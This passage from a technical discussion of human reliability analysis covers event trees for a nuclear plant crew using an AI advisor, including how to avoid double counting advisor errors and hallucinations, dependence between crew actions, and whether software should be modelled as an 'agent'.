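The agent view gives the advisor's mistake and the resulting crew mistake separate events, but the tree counts the accident only once because it multiplies their probabilities along a single path. That path requires both "the advisor is wrong" and "the crew accepts wrong advice", and it contributes 0.42 in the case with failed detectors.

Mixing the two models double counts the advisor's failures. The crew's average error probability with the advisor, 0.53, already includes the effect of wrong advice, so adding 0.42 for the advisor's failure would wrongly raise the total to 0.95. Each crew probability in the tree must therefore apply to only one branch.

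Some proposed lists of events make the same mistake more likely. An undated wiki article, *human reliability analysis*, suggests separate events for following incorrect AI advice and for failing to detect a hallucination (a false statement the AI invents). A crew that believes a hallucination and acts on it has done both. The crew followed the advice because it didn't detect the hallucination, so that failure belongs inside the first event.

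The analyst also has to consider how one step affects the next. *The Risk Institute at the Probabilistic Safety Assessment and Management Conference* (UCLA Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences, 2026) describes a Bayesian method that separates the direct effect of an earlier action from the effect of factors that both actions share. In its test case, a valve operation at a nuclear plant, dependence did not always increase risk. It may not increase risk here either. A crew that rejects wrong advice may have noticed the rising generator level, and if so, its next diagnosis should be better than the unaided value of 0.45. Using 0.45 for u may therefore make the advisor look somewhat worse than it is.

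### The trouble with calling it an agent

Words such as "agent" and "teammate" can lead an analyst to give software credit that is justified only for people. The data on peer-checking come from people who can ask a colleague why a level is still rising. An AI advisor that agrees with the supervisor has not checked the supervisor's reasoning and is not responsible for the result. The wiki article recommends using IDHEAS's teamwork function to model exchanges with AI, although that function covers only teams of people.

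This is a good reason to question the word "agent" but a weak reason to change the tree. The event "advisor ranks a coolant leak first during a tube rupture" describes an observable output, and it implies no more about intentions than "detector reads normal" does. Analysts who dislike the word "agent" can stop using it and still keep the event in the tree.

The objection is stronger against describing software with a model of human thinking, as concurrent task analysis does. The headings of information, decision and action help show where the crew and the software depend on each other, but they are less useful for predicting how a trained model fails. A tiny change in one reading can reverse the model's ranking without anything resembling a lapse of attention. Larwood and colleagues' questions are better suited to predicting such failures. They include how much the output changes when the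 input changes slightly, and whether performance declines gradually near the limits of the system's intended use. Engineers can answer both by testing the advisor, and the answers help them estimate w.
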